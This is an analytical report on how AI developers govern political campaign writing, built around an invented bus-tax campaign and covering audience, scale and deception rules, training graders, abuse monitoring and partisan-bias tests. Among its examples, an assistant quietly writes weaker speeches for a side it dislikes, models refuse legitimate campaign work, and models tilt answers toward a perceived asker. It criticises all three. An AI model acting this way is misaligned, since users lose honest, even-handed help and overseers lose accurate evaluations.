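The rules also affect the honest alternative to (e), in which a campaign gives its supporters a template letter to send to the council. OpenAI would probably bar the template along with the forgeries, because the campaign is producing comments for distribution in favour of a ballot measure. Anthropic would allow it, since the people who sign it exist and agree with it. OpenAI would be more likely to allow a supporter to use ChatGPT for help with her own letter, although its usage policies also prohibit lobbying, and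 it isn't clear when a single letter to a council counts as lobbying.

### Are audience rules worth their cost?

A message sent only to renters escapes much of the criticism that keeps public arguments honest, and an assistant makes it easy to produce hundreds of such messages. A developer that limits persuasion aimed at particular groups pushes campaigns towards arguments they are willing to make to everyone. The rule is also practical to apply because users often state the intended audience in their request.

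Campaigns usually have innocent reasons for choosing an audience, such as a change to one bus route or the need for a Spanish translation. A developer that bars all targeted messages therefore blocks a lot of useful information. If it bars only manipulation, the content matters more than the audience, because a false leaflet sent to everyone may do more harm than a true one sent to renters.

Audience rules are also easy to avoid. A campaign can ask for a message about late-night buses without mentioning renters, then send it only to apartment buildings. Because the assistant refuses staff who say who will read the leaflet and helps those who don't, campaigns gradually learn to tell it less. This makes it harder for the assistant to spot contradictory promises or an unsuitable mailing list.

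Experiments have found modest and inconsistent gains from tailoring messages, so a general ban on tailoring would prevent little extra persuasion. The case for restricting the use of private data is stronger, because using it is invasive whether or not it wins votes.

### Scale rules and small campaigns

Sending a million individually written persuasive emails might change how politics works, even though sending one is normal. People could struggle to tell which messages deserve attention, and officials could lose track of what the public thinks. These effects come from the total volume, so a developer that judged each message separately might approve all of them and still contribute to the problem. A limit on scale addresses the volume directly and can be reversed, whereas a campaign industry that depended on automated outreach would be hard to dismantle.

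The best argument for scale rules may be that they don't require a developer to judge political claims. OpenAI can bar segmented emails without deciding whether the bus tax would hurt the poor or whether older residents are right to be afraid. Both sides get the same answer when they ask for the same kind of product. Requiring a person to deliver the words also keeps someone clearly responsible for them.

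The same rule can still affect some campaigns more than others. Suppose a freelance copywriter charges $60 an hour and takes ten hours to write twenty versions of an ad. That $600 would be 20% of a $3,000 campaign budget but 0.2% of a $300,000 one. The small campaign probably couldn't afford to test twenty versions anyway, so losing help with its only leaflet and its weekly email would hurt it more. The rule would hardly affect a campaign that has a hundred volunteers who write well or already employs an agency.

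An assistant also can't judge scale from a single conversation. Suppose a user asks for 150 words on why Route 7 should be kept. OpenAI allows ChatGPT to write this as talking points for a council meeting but not as a campaign email to 10,000 people. The text could be the same in both cases, and the user may not have decided how to use it. She could also ask ChatGPT for a speech and paste it into an email.

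OpenAI can detect mass political messaging more easily than its model can, because it can look for patterns across an account, such as hundreds of similar requests. The model has more evidence of scale when it works as an agent, for example when someone has connected it to a texting service with 40,000 numbers. A condition based on scale therefore makes more sense for using an account or a tool than for answering one question in a chat.

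It is hard to tell how closely campaigns follow OpenAI's restrictions. Most of the consultants in the AAPC survey used ChatGPT, and campaign professionals commonly use AI to draft copy. Some of that copy will have been speeches and internal documents, and some came from other assistants. But if much of it was emails and ads written with ChatGPT, the restrictions mainly put campaigns that comply at a disadvantage.

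### Deception rules and truthful exploitation

Deception obviously wrongs the reader, and a rule against it applies equally to an email, a speech and a letter to one voter. The developer doesn't have to decide whether a post about bus funding counts as campaigning or whether 500 emails are too many. An honest campaign can get help with nearly everything. The rule covers both a company selling heaters and one lobbying against a heater regulation.

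Broad bans affect many people who have done nothing wrong, and Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives some idea of how many. It reports on 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of conversations in the United States were specifically about elections or voting, and about 0.002% violated the company's election policies, or roughly one violation for every 250 conversations about elections. The figures cover only Anthropic's consumer app, so they exclude vendors that run campaign tools through other products, and they may miss violations that looked like ordinary requests. They also don't measure the damage a single violation can do, since one request can produce hundreds of fake comments.

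Rules against deception don't cover messages that are true but cruel. The campaign for the tax could find recently widowed residents through public death notices and write to each of them: "You used to drive to the clinic together. Now you are on your own, and Route 7 is the only bus on your street." If the campaign signs the letter and every sentence is accurate, a rule against deception would allow it. Anthropic's clause on exploiting people in a specific social situation might cover the letter, but this is uncertain because the clause's examples are financial.

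The letter would be harmless and nearly as informative if it left out the line about driving together and went to everyone on the street. An assistant could catch the problem by asking whether the plan depends on a recipient's weakness, or by imagining explaining to the widow why she received the letter. So developers need a rule against exploitation as well as one against deception, and they should include political examples in it instead of leaving the assistant to extend a ban on pyramid schemes.

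Judging deception requires judging facts, and the developer can get them wrong. Anthropic's policy covers misleading political information as well as false information, and opponents will often call each other's claims misleading. A claim that a transit stop will move can be checked against the route map, but a claim that a tax will drive shoppers to the next town is a forecast and can't be checked that way. If the assistant treats contested forecasts as false whenever they come from one side, a rule that looks neutral will favor the other side. The assistant should refuse only claims that the evidence clearly contradicts, and help campaigns present contested forecasts as predictions.

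Rules about hidden sponsors could also catch people who speak anonymously for themselves. A bus driver who asks Claude for an unsigned letter because she fears her manager is in a sense concealing its sponsor, as Margaret McIntyre did with some of her leaflets. Anthropic could avoid this by defining sponsorship as paying for or organizing someone else's speech. The driver could then stay anonymous, but a company could not hide that it funded a supposedly independent residents' group.

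### From full help to refusal

A rule should specify how the assistant should respond as well as what is forbidden. An assistant that can only comply or refuse will treat a mailer with one false sentence the same way as a forged letter.

For the speech in (a), the assistant should write the best speech it can for each side, without lecturing on the other side's merits or adding a disclaimer the campaign didn't ask for. If the campaign supplies a doubtful figure, the assistant can mention that in a sentence after the draft. Under Anthropic's rules, the twenty ads in (b) should get the same treatment once their claims have sources.

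The assistant should help with the mailer in (d), but with changes. It writes a message that serves the campaign's legitimate aim and lists what it changed and why. The campaign can then correct a mistake, perhaps by producing a newer budget. If the assistant softened the mailer without explanation, the staff might assume they had received its best work.

Partial help is more suitable when a request contains separate tasks. In (c), the assistant can write the renter leaflet, the retiree leaflet and a reply to the voter who asked about evening buses, but decline to write to people marked as anxious by an analysis of their posts. OpenAI's related advice to its models is to be explicit about any instruction they can't fulfil, then try to follow the rest. The assistant should say what it left out, or a busy staff member may think the whole job is finished.

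For (e), the assistant should refuse and offer an alternative that serves the same legitimate purpose, such as a template for real supporters. A good alternative is something the campaign could use that day, rather than advice to "consider ethical outreach." If the request has no legitimate purpose, such as one for leaflets with the wrong voting date to keep opponents at home, the assistant can decline without offering an alternative.

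The right response to a request may depend on which company's rules apply. If a campaign asks ChatGPT for the twenty ads in (b), the assistant should refuse and offer an alternative that OpenAI allows, such as suggesting slogans for a speaker, summarizing the transit budget or analysing the survey results. It should also explain that OpenAI restricts mass campaign material for every side. Otherwise, the campaign against the tax might reasonably suspect that the assistant had objected to its argument.

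Quietly producing worse work is the one response no rule should permit. If an assistant disapproves of a campaign and gives it a dull speech or leaves out its best argument, the campaign can't appeal and may not notice. An open refusal is frustrating, but the staff can challenge it, rewrite the request or use another product.

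## Training the model and enforcing the rules

Publishing a rule does not change how a model behaves. When Anthropic dropped its ban on personalized campaign targeting in November 2026, any reluctance that Claude had learned under the old policy would have remained until the company changed the training, the instructions or the filters around the model. A developer has to teach the model each rule, then look for violations that the model missed or could not detect.

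### From a written rule to a trained response

To teach a model not to write letters in the names of invented people, a developer first collects requests that break the rule and requests that don't. Request (e) clearly breaks it. A template for real supporters, a novelist's letter from a fictional bus passenger and a bus driver's unsigned complaint are all acceptable, although they use most of the same words as the forgery. The training data needs many of these near misses, because a model trained only on forgeries may treat all letters to councils as dangerous and refuse to help the driver.

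The developer also needs examples of good and bad answers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company's specification includes short examples that pair a compliant response with a violation, usually for a hard request near the boundary of a rule. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant response is a business plan, and the violation starts with the ethics of selling tobacco. A political equivalent would be two speeches against the bus tax, where the violation opens with a paragraph on why public transport matters.

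Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on selected material. In the simplest version, the model learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes several responses to each request, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. People can't score millions of responses, so the grader is often another model. It may be a language model that reads the rule and applies it, or a reward model trained to predict the scores people would give. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes rewarding Claude for responses that reflect a set of values and traits, including engaging with different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour.

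A system prompt is the instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A developer can rewrite it in an afternoon, without retraining the model. Anthropic uses one to repeat its instructions on political neutrality in every conversation on Claude.ai. But a vendor that builds a texting service on Claude writes its own system prompt, and may legitimately tell the model to argue for the bus tax. The vendor might not tell the model to refuse to invent residents, so that refusal has to come from training. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages in its own products to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity.

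Anthropic's *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024) gives early measurements of both methods, using questions about how to vote in EU elections. The model referred people to authoritative sources 10.4% more often after the company added a reward for doing so. However, this compared Claude 2 with the newer Claude 3 Opus, so the reward may not explain all of the gain. Claude mentioned its knowledge cutoff date 47.2% more often when the system prompt stated it. This was easier to achieve than the referrals, since the model only had to repeat a date from its instructions.

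OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow the Model Spec. The behaviour it describes can be up to about three months ahead of the current models, and no training can cover every request that people will make. Training can also produce the right answers for the wrong reasons. For example, a model might learn to refuse request (e) because of the number 300, and then write thirty fake letters for someone else.

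### How a grader can favour one side

A grader can introduce a political bias that nobody intended. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay and colleagues (2024) gave reward models thousands of pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic. Reward models trained on human preferences tended to score the left-leaning statements higher. So did reward models that the researchers had trained only to recognize true statements, and the bias was larger in larger models. A developer therefore can't assume that a grader trained on factual material will be neutral. But the study tested graders from 2024 on short opinions, so its results don't show how current graders would score a campaign speech.

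Suppose a grader scores speeches out of ten but adds a point whenever a speech praises buses. For each campaign, the model writes a wholehearted speech and a hedged one that concedes something to the other side.

| Speech | Real quality | Grader's score |
|---|---|---|
| For the tax, wholehearted | 8 | 9 |
| For the tax, hedged | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| Against the tax, wholehearted | 8 | 8 |
| Against the tax, hedged, with a paragraph praising buses | 7.5 | 8.5 |

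Many reinforcement learning methods compare responses to the same request. Both speeches for the tax get the extra point, so the wholehearted one still scores higher. Of the speeches against the tax, only the hedged one gets it, and that is enough to make it score higher. After enough such examples, the model would write wholehearted speeches for one side and lukewarm ones for the other, even though no single score was far wrong.

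Mirrored training examples would expose the problem. The developer includes requests from both campaigns, with the same two kinds of draft for each, and checks whether the grader ranks the drafts in the same order for both. In the table, the grader ranks them in a different order for each campaign, which is a sign of bias even if nobody can say what score a good speech deserves. The developer can then correct the grader or discard its scores for that pair of requests.

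The examples should also vary which side is right. If the opponents' mailers always contain the false claim about bus stops, the model may learn to distrust people who oppose taxes instead of learning to check the map. In half of the examples, the map should show that the stops will move and that the campaign for the tax is wrong to deny it.

Hiding the political side from the grader is harder, because a speech usually reveals it in the first line. But a developer can split the grading. One grader could check a single claim against the transit budget without being told who wants to use the claim. Another could read only the assistant's remarks before and after the speech, with the subject blanked out, and judge whether they lecture the user. Judging the speech's quality still requires reading all of it, so the developer could recruit graders from both sides for that and compare their scores.

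Graders also make mistakes unrelated to political party. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) audited 16 models against developers' published rules, using language models as judges. Under one OpenAI rule, the assistant should try to prevent imminent harm but give only generic advice. When models explained how to perform CPR, the judges marked the answers as violations, although CPR could save the person's life. A judge that read a rule against targeted political persuasion just as literally might penalize a Spanish translation of a leaflet. If a developer used those judgments as rewards, it would train the model to refuse translations.

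### What the model sees and what monitors see

Monitoring detects some signs of abuse that even a perfectly trained model can't identify from a single conversation. The table shows where different signs would appear in the bus campaigns.

| Sign | Example | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | A mailer announces the loss of a stop that the map keeps | In the conversation, if the model has the map |
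| Invented identity | A letter from "Rebecca, 71", who doesn't exist | In the conversation, if the user says so |
| Stated intent | "The council has to think these are real people" | In the conversation |
| Volume | One account asks for a single letter in each of 300 conversations | In the account's history |
| Coordination | Twelve accounts opened on the same day all ask for letters about Route 7 | Only across accounts |
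| Distribution | The letters go to the council | In tool records if the assistant sends them; otherwise outside the developer's view |

The model should act on the first three signs and leave the others to the monitors, unless it is working as an agent and can see a mailing list. If it treated every letter to a council as possibly one of 300, it would turn away the bus driver and hundreds of people like her to hinder one forger. Monitors have no reason to judge the tone of a single signed speech.

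In 2024, Anthropic's automated monitoring included a version of Claude fine-tuned to check requests and responses against the usage policy in real time. The company retrained this classifier regularly as the policy changed. Without retraining, it would keep flagging campaigns for work that a new policy permits. Anthropic also has a threat intelligence team that investigates coordinated abuse, and the company says it shares its findings with authorities and other companies where appropriate. OpenAI has similar teams, which can restrict or close accounts.

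Refused requests can still be useful evidence. If a user asks for fake residents twenty times and the model declines every time, no conversation has produced any harm, but the account is probably worth reviewing.

Once a letter has been sent, however, the recipient may know more about it than the developer does. The air quality officials in Los Angeles had the names of the supposed senders and could ask them whether they had written the letters. A developer that wants to find forgeries needs a way for councils to report suspicious letters.

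Monitoring can harm honest users too. A campaign's drafts reveal its strategy, and a reviewer at an AI company might read drafts from both bus campaigns in the same week. The company may have its own interest in who wins. It should limit reviewers to conversations flagged by a classifier or an outside report, keep a record of who opened them, and hide the campaign's name when the reviewer doesn't need it.

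### OpenAI's decision on persuasion

A developer can test how persuasive a model is before release or monitor for misuse afterwards. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped assessing new models for their ability to persuade or manipulate people under its Preparedness Framework, which deals with the most serious dangers from its models. Instead, it would rely on its terms of service, which restrict campaigning and lobbying, and monitor use for violations.

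Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that fights AI-manipulated media, called the change a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings, objected that it ignored context, since persuasion may be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more generally that companies might give a risk less priority just as their systems came close to posing it.

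An AI safety researcher at another organization, who spoke anonymously because he was not authorized to comment, found the decision reasonable. He argued that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and that its risks are less clear-cut than those of a model helping someone make a biological weapon. A persuasive model can also do good. Goldman and Kahn mention research in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

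Later experiments weaken the first part of the researcher's argument by showing that such tests are possible, though expensive. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the persuasive effects of 19 models, and Google DeepMind tested Gemini on more than 10,000 people. These tests still can't predict how many people will talk to a campaign's bot or believe it a month later, because that depends on how campaigns use the model. The covert chatbot that barely changed anyone's opinion in eight weeks is an example of how a model's effect in use can differ from its test results.

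The critics still have the better argument on testing, because monitoring begins only after a model is released. A developer that tests a new model before release could find that it is twice as persuasive as the last one and still have time to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI was right to treat political persuasion as largely a matter of how people use its models, but that was a poor reason to stop measuring it. The decision also made OpenAI rely more on terms of service that it had struggled to enforce two years earlier.

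### Do the models follow the rules?

In March 2023, OpenAI banned campaign material aimed at particular demographic groups. That August, The Washington Post reported in *ChatGPT breaks its own rules on political messages* that ChatGPT would still write a message urging suburban women in their forties to vote for Donald Trump, and another making the case for Joe Biden to city dwellers in their twenties. OpenAI told the newspaper that it was developing safeguards but didn't want to accidentally block useful material, such as campaigns to prevent disease.

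The Post tried a few requests. In 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested models far more systematically, with 2,360 prompts based on rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used one of each developer's models to judge whether that developer's models followed its rules. Average compliance was 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google, whose rules came from a 2022 research project. These scores are low for what the researchers consider a minimum standard. Using judges from the other companies made little difference, so judging by a developer's own model doesn't seem to have inflated the scores much.

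GPT-4.1, then one of OpenAI's main models, scored 79% overall on OpenAI's rules but lower on the rule against political manipulation. That rule is less clear than most, as the renter leaflet shows, and some of the failures may have been disagreements about its meaning. The test also used only 20 prompts for each rule, so a single answer changed a rule's score by five percentage points. OpenAI's models did relatively well at presenting varied political opinions and at refusing without passing judgment.

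Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts to produce a mixture of good and bad responses, so these results don't show that GPT-4.1 broke the rules in a fifth of ordinary conversations. They also used GPT-4.1's responses to develop the prompts, which may have made the test harder for that model than for others.

In April 2026, Anthropic published results from a test with 300 harmful election requests, such as attempts to produce misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to all but one (99.8%). The legitimate requests matter because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones.

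A model that handles all 300 harmful test requests correctly could still fail on up to about 1% of similar ones. Results were worse in longer exchanges. When Anthropic simulated influence operations over several turns, Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 94%. Those tests did not include the monitoring and system prompt that Anthropic adds when it releases a model, so they probably overstate how often such an operation would succeed, although a persistent operator needs only some attempts to work.

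Anthropic also tested for the first time whether its models could run an influence operation from start to finish without a person prompting each step. With training and safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, a more advanced model, completed more than half the tasks. Anthropic judged that both would still need substantial human direction.

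These percentages can't be compared to show that models improved between 2023 and 2026, because each test used different requests and a different standard. Anthropic also wrote and graded its own. The results do suggest that models now handle most obvious cases properly when they appear in a single request, and that longer campaigns need monitoring as well.

### How often people break the rules

In Anthropic's October 2026 sample, 0.002% of conversations broke its election rules, while about 5.75% of conversations in the United States touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Only 0.01% asked Claude whom or what to vote for. The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) describes the whole sample of 250,000 as American. If so, about five conversations broke the rules, a count small enough to be consistent with a true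 rate anywhere from about 0.0006% to 0.005%.

Political use rose as the vote approached. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of American conversations on Election Day touched on politics, and more than 5% were specifically about elections or voting, roughly ten times the share in the earlier sample. Anthropic says misuse remained rare. Most people wanted information, which *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* also found in data Anthropic had released. But in less prominent contests, including ballot measures, people were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote. In a real bus tax vote, Claude might therefore help a campaign write its leaflets in one conversation and help an undecided voter in the next.

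### Why most alarms would be false

Rare violations are difficult to police. Suppose a developer runs a classifier on ten million conversations, of which 200, or 0.002%, break the election rules. Suppose also that the classifier detects 99% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent conversations, which is better than many real systems would achieve. The classifier would correctly flag 198 conversations and wrongly flag about 10,000, so fewer than 2% of the flags would be real violations.

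The false alarm rate matters much more here than the detection rate:

| False alarm rate | Real violations flagged | Innocent conversations flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 198 | 10,000 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 198 | 1,000 | 17% |
| 0.001% | 198 | 100 | 66% |

Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would find two more violations and leave the 10,000 mistakes in place.

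If a classifier for election abuse had an error rate of 0.1%, its false alarms would probably fall mostly on conversations about elections, since it is unlikely to flag unrelated ones. At October's rate, about 51,000 of the ten million conversations would be about elections, and if all the false alarms came from those, the classifier would wrongly flag nearly one in five. The people affected would be campaign workers, students and residents writing to their councils. If the developer closed accounts automatically, it would do more damage to political speech than the forgers did.

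Developers should usually review a flagged conversation before imposing a penalty. At two minutes each, 10,198 flagged conversations would take about 340 hours to read, or more than a full working week for eight people. A large developer could manage that, but it would be much harder if flags rose tenfold on Election Day along with election conversations. A second model could sort the flags first, if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the classifier.

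Reviewers can also find context that a classifier may have missed. A request for ten false claims about a bus measure looks like disinformation until the user explains in the next message that they are for a school lesson on checking sources. In borderline cases, reviewers could see the conversation with the two sides' names swapped, which would make it harder for their own politics to affect the decision.

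Counting flags by account removes many of the mistakes. Suppose the ten million conversations come from a million accounts, each with ten conversations. If false alarms occur at random, about 45 innocent accounts would receive two or more flags, and probably none would receive three. If the 200 violations came from 20 accounts that each made ten, almost all of those accounts would receive at least nine flags. A developer that investigated only accounts with three or more flags would find all the heavy abusers and investigate very few innocent people.

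False alarms cluster on certain accounts. A teacher who runs a course on propaganda might trigger the classifier every week, and so might a journalist who studies fake letters. A high count therefore justifies investigating an account, but not closing it without reading anything. The rule of three flags would also miss 200 people who each forged one letter, as well as an operator who spread the work over many accounts. Stopping the 200 people depends mostly on the model refusing each request. To find the operator, investigators need to compare accounts for shared wording, payment details or times of use.

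If a developer wrongly suspends the campaign against the bus tax ten days before the vote, an apology two weeks later will come too late to help. Except in flagrant cases such as request (e), the developer should first block only the particular task, tell the campaign which rule it appears to have broken, and have a person answer any appeal within a day.

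## Testing for partisan skew

A developer that wrongly suspends the campaign against the bus tax could have made an isolated mistake. Its product has a partisan skew if such mistakes affect one political side more often. No single case can reveal that skew, so the developer has to decide what should be equal between the sides and then compare many responses.

### Four kinds of equality

Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) holds that true political neutrality is impossible for AI. It describes eight ways to approximate it in a single response, in a whole system or across the market. For campaign writing, a developer could try to equalize four things:

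| What should be equal | What a tester compares | In the bus case |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Responses to mirrored prompts | Both campaigns get a speech and neither gets a lecture |
| Quality | The texts themselves | Each campaign's staff would be as willing to use their speech |
| Refusal rates | The share of each side's real requests that the assistant refuses | It turns away 5% of requests from each campaign |
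| Political effect | How far the texts move voters | Each speech gains its side two points |

Refusing only false mailers can conflict with refusing both sides at equal rates. Suppose each campaign asks for 100 mailers, and the route map contradicts a claim in 4 of the supporters' requests and 12 of the opponents'. An assistant that declines only those requests will refuse the opponents three times as often. To equalize the rates, it would have to write eight false mailers for the opponents or refuse eight accurate ones for the supporters.

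Equal treatment doesn't guarantee equal quality. A model trained on thousands of speeches in favour of public transport and very few against it could write a lively speech for supporters and a stale one for opponents, even if it never refuses either side. The developer would have to give the weaker side extra attention in training to make the two speeches equally good.

Equal political effect is the least reasonable goal. If most voters already dislike sales taxes, equally good speeches for and against them will probably move voters by different amounts, and the assistant could equalize the effect only by writing a worse speech for one side. Effects are also hard to interpret. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) tested spoken conversations about feminism and found that a model's persuasiveness and rhetorical techniques both depended on which position it was told to defend. When it had no instructions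 to persuade people, the model still moved them towards the view that feminism has not gone far enough. It may have argued better for the position its training favoured, or its listeners may have been more willing to accept that position.

A developer should aim for equal treatment and equal quality. An unequal refusal rate or effect is a reason to read the responses, but the developer shouldn't force the numbers to match.

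### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic has reported on political bias with each new model since February 2025. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated version of the company's test, which other developers can download and run.

The test begins with a contested topic, such as healthcare, and two requests that approach it from opposing perspectives. There are 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. They cover nine types of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence. The model answers each request once, with no follow-up. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main results, then grades the answers on three measures:

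- Even-handedness compares the depth, engagement and evidence of the two answers. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score poorly.
- Opposing perspectives records whether an answer includes caveats or counterarguments.
- Refusals records whether the model declined the task.

The refusal measure is necessary because a model could score perfectly on even-handedness by refusing everyone. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) adapts Anthropic's procedure and reprints the grading instructions, which count a model as consistent if it declines both requests.

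In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's paired requests on newer models. The table shows the even-handedness scores from their tests and Anthropic's.

| Developer | Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 | Phan and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97% | – | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 91% |
| xAI | Grok 4: 96% | – | Grok 4.3: 53% |
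| Anthropic | Opus 4.1: 95%; Sonnet 4.5: 94% | Opus 4.7: 95%; Sonnet 4.6: 96% | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 89% | – | GPT-5.5: 90% |
| Meta | Llama 4: 66% | – | – |
| DeepSeek | – | – | V4 Pro: 82% |

The sharp fall from Grok 4 to Grok 4.3 may be partly due to the two teams using different settings, which matter a good deal in this test. In 2025, Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts and GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Claude's prompt told it to be even-handed, so Claude's score may not apply to a campaign tool that runs on its vendor's own prompt.

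A high score can also hide a skew, because it doesn't show which side received the worse answers. If 95% means that about 68 of the 1,350 pairs were uneven, each side could have received the better answer in 34 of them, or one side could have received it in 60 and the other in 8.

Evaluators should interpret the measure of opposing perspectives differently for campaign work. Opus 4.1 acknowledged the other side in 46% of its answers, more than any other model, and Anthropic presents this as a sign that the model considers counterarguments. That may suit a voter who asks about the bus tax, but not a speechwriter. In a test of campaign writing, the assistant should add few concessions the user didn't ask for, and should do so equally often for both sides.

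Anthropic also lists some of the character traits it has trained into Claude since early 2024, including one to avoid rhetoric that could "be used for political ads or propaganda". A model that still followed that trait might balk at honest ads for both bus campaigns. Anthropic's current policy allows such ads, but the even-handedness score would not reveal the problem.

### Can the graders be trusted?

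Anthropic checked its grader by having other models grade some of the same answers. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5's grades agreed with Opus 4.1's on 94% of pairs and with GPT-5's on 92%. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed only 85% of the time.

These percentages are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because most pairs pass. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the models similar overall scores (r = 0.86), which is more reassuring.

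In an appendix about a sample of 250 prompts, Anthropic reports that its two graders, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 passed some pairs that Sonnet 4.5 failed. In some of these, one answer said only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed. In others, one side's answer had noticeably better arguments and evidence. A lenient grader could therefore approve an assistant that writes weaker drafts for one side, which would matter to a campaign.

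Amayuelas and colleagues found a wider gap between graders. When three models graded the same 2,419 pairs, the share rated even-handed ranged from 85.9% for Gemini 3 Flash to 97.2% for GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers reread 12 of the disputed pairs and sided with Gemini, the stricter grader, in 11. The third grader, Cohere's Command-A, rated its own answers as even-handed 12.9 percentage points more often than the other two did, so a developer that used such a model to grade its own answers would publish an inflated score.

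Graders can also have political biases. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content.

One remedy is to use graders with different leanings and tell them exactly what neutrality means. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) did both when comparing encyclopedia articles. Its definition covered eight points, including fair space for all significant viewpoints and a clear separation of fact from opinion. A campaign speech would fail most of them, so a tester would need a different definition for requests such as (a).

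Telling one model to play a conservative and then a progressive is a poor substitute for graders who disagree. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) tested how likely six small open-weight models said they were to endorse various tweets, on a scale from 1 to 5. For tweets with no persuasion techniques, the average rating was 3.36 when the models played left-leaning users and 3.43 when they played right-leaning ones. For tweets with techniques such as slogans, name-calling or appeals to fear, the left-leaning average was only 2.41, while the right-leaning average was still 3.43. The models may have been acting out a stereotype of conservatives as fond of propaganda. A grader with that stereotype would probably approve cruder speeches for the right than for the left.

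### Bias in framing

Two answers of equal length and detail can still treat their subjects differently. Phan and colleagues measured this with 50 pairs of subjects, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan. They asked models to argue for and against each subject. One grader compared the framing of the two answers using a list of 38 techniques, including selective caveats and unequal scepticism. Another grader scored how helpful each answer was.

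Leading models scored between 25% and 47% for consistent framing and between 64% and 88% for helpfulness. The framing score is an average of ratings on a three-point scale, so 40% doesn't mean that 40% of the pairs were fair. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered a narrower critique of certain doctrines and movements.

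Some differences between paired subjects could justify different answers. Obama and Reagan had different records, and an accurate criticism of one may have no equivalent for the other. Equivalent requests are easier to write about an invented bus measure, because the tester controls the facts.

Phan and colleagues measured framing and helpfulness separately because a model can improve one while worsening the other. For example, a model that hedges every answer will look balanced but be of little use. When the researchers gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, framing became more consistent, but helpfulness fell by about the same amount. In campaign work, a model with this problem could treat both sides evenly by writing equally bland speeches for each.

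### OpenAI's questions

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that covers 100 topics, with five versions of a question for each: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, and emotionally charged in either direction. The charged questions include why the military isn't stopping an invasion at the border and why the country pays for "racist border militarization".

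GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, graded each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side unfairly, and refusing without good reason. Scores ran from 0 (no bias) to 1. Among the older models, the worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Strongly charged liberal questions drew more biased answers than charged conservative ones.

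OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed signs of political bias. Most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics, so the figure shows little about how often its political answers are biased. If one response in a hundred were political, up to 1% of the political responses could be biased.

The test isn't suitable for judging campaign writing. A speech against the bus tax is supposed to amplify the campaign's view, and the grader would count that amplification as a fault. OpenAI's definition of unfair coverage makes an exception when a user asks for one side, but the test's prompts are not requests for campaign material.

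An assistant's answers can also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six models shifted their answers right by 0.060 to 0.092 on the study's scale when the person asking seemed conservative. When the person seemed progressive, they shifted left by only 0.003 to 0.017. One explanation is that the models were already answering as if the tester wanted left-leaning answers. A campaign worker reveals her side in nearly every request, so a test with anonymous questions may not predict how the assistant will treat her.

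### Slant as users perceive it

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked people, rather than models, to judge slant. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations comparing anonymized answers from 24 models on 30 political topics.

Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats, but Democrats also perceived one in models from seven of the eight companies. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Models from xAI, which advertises its commitment to unbiased answers, had the second strongest. On average, people's ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's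 models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

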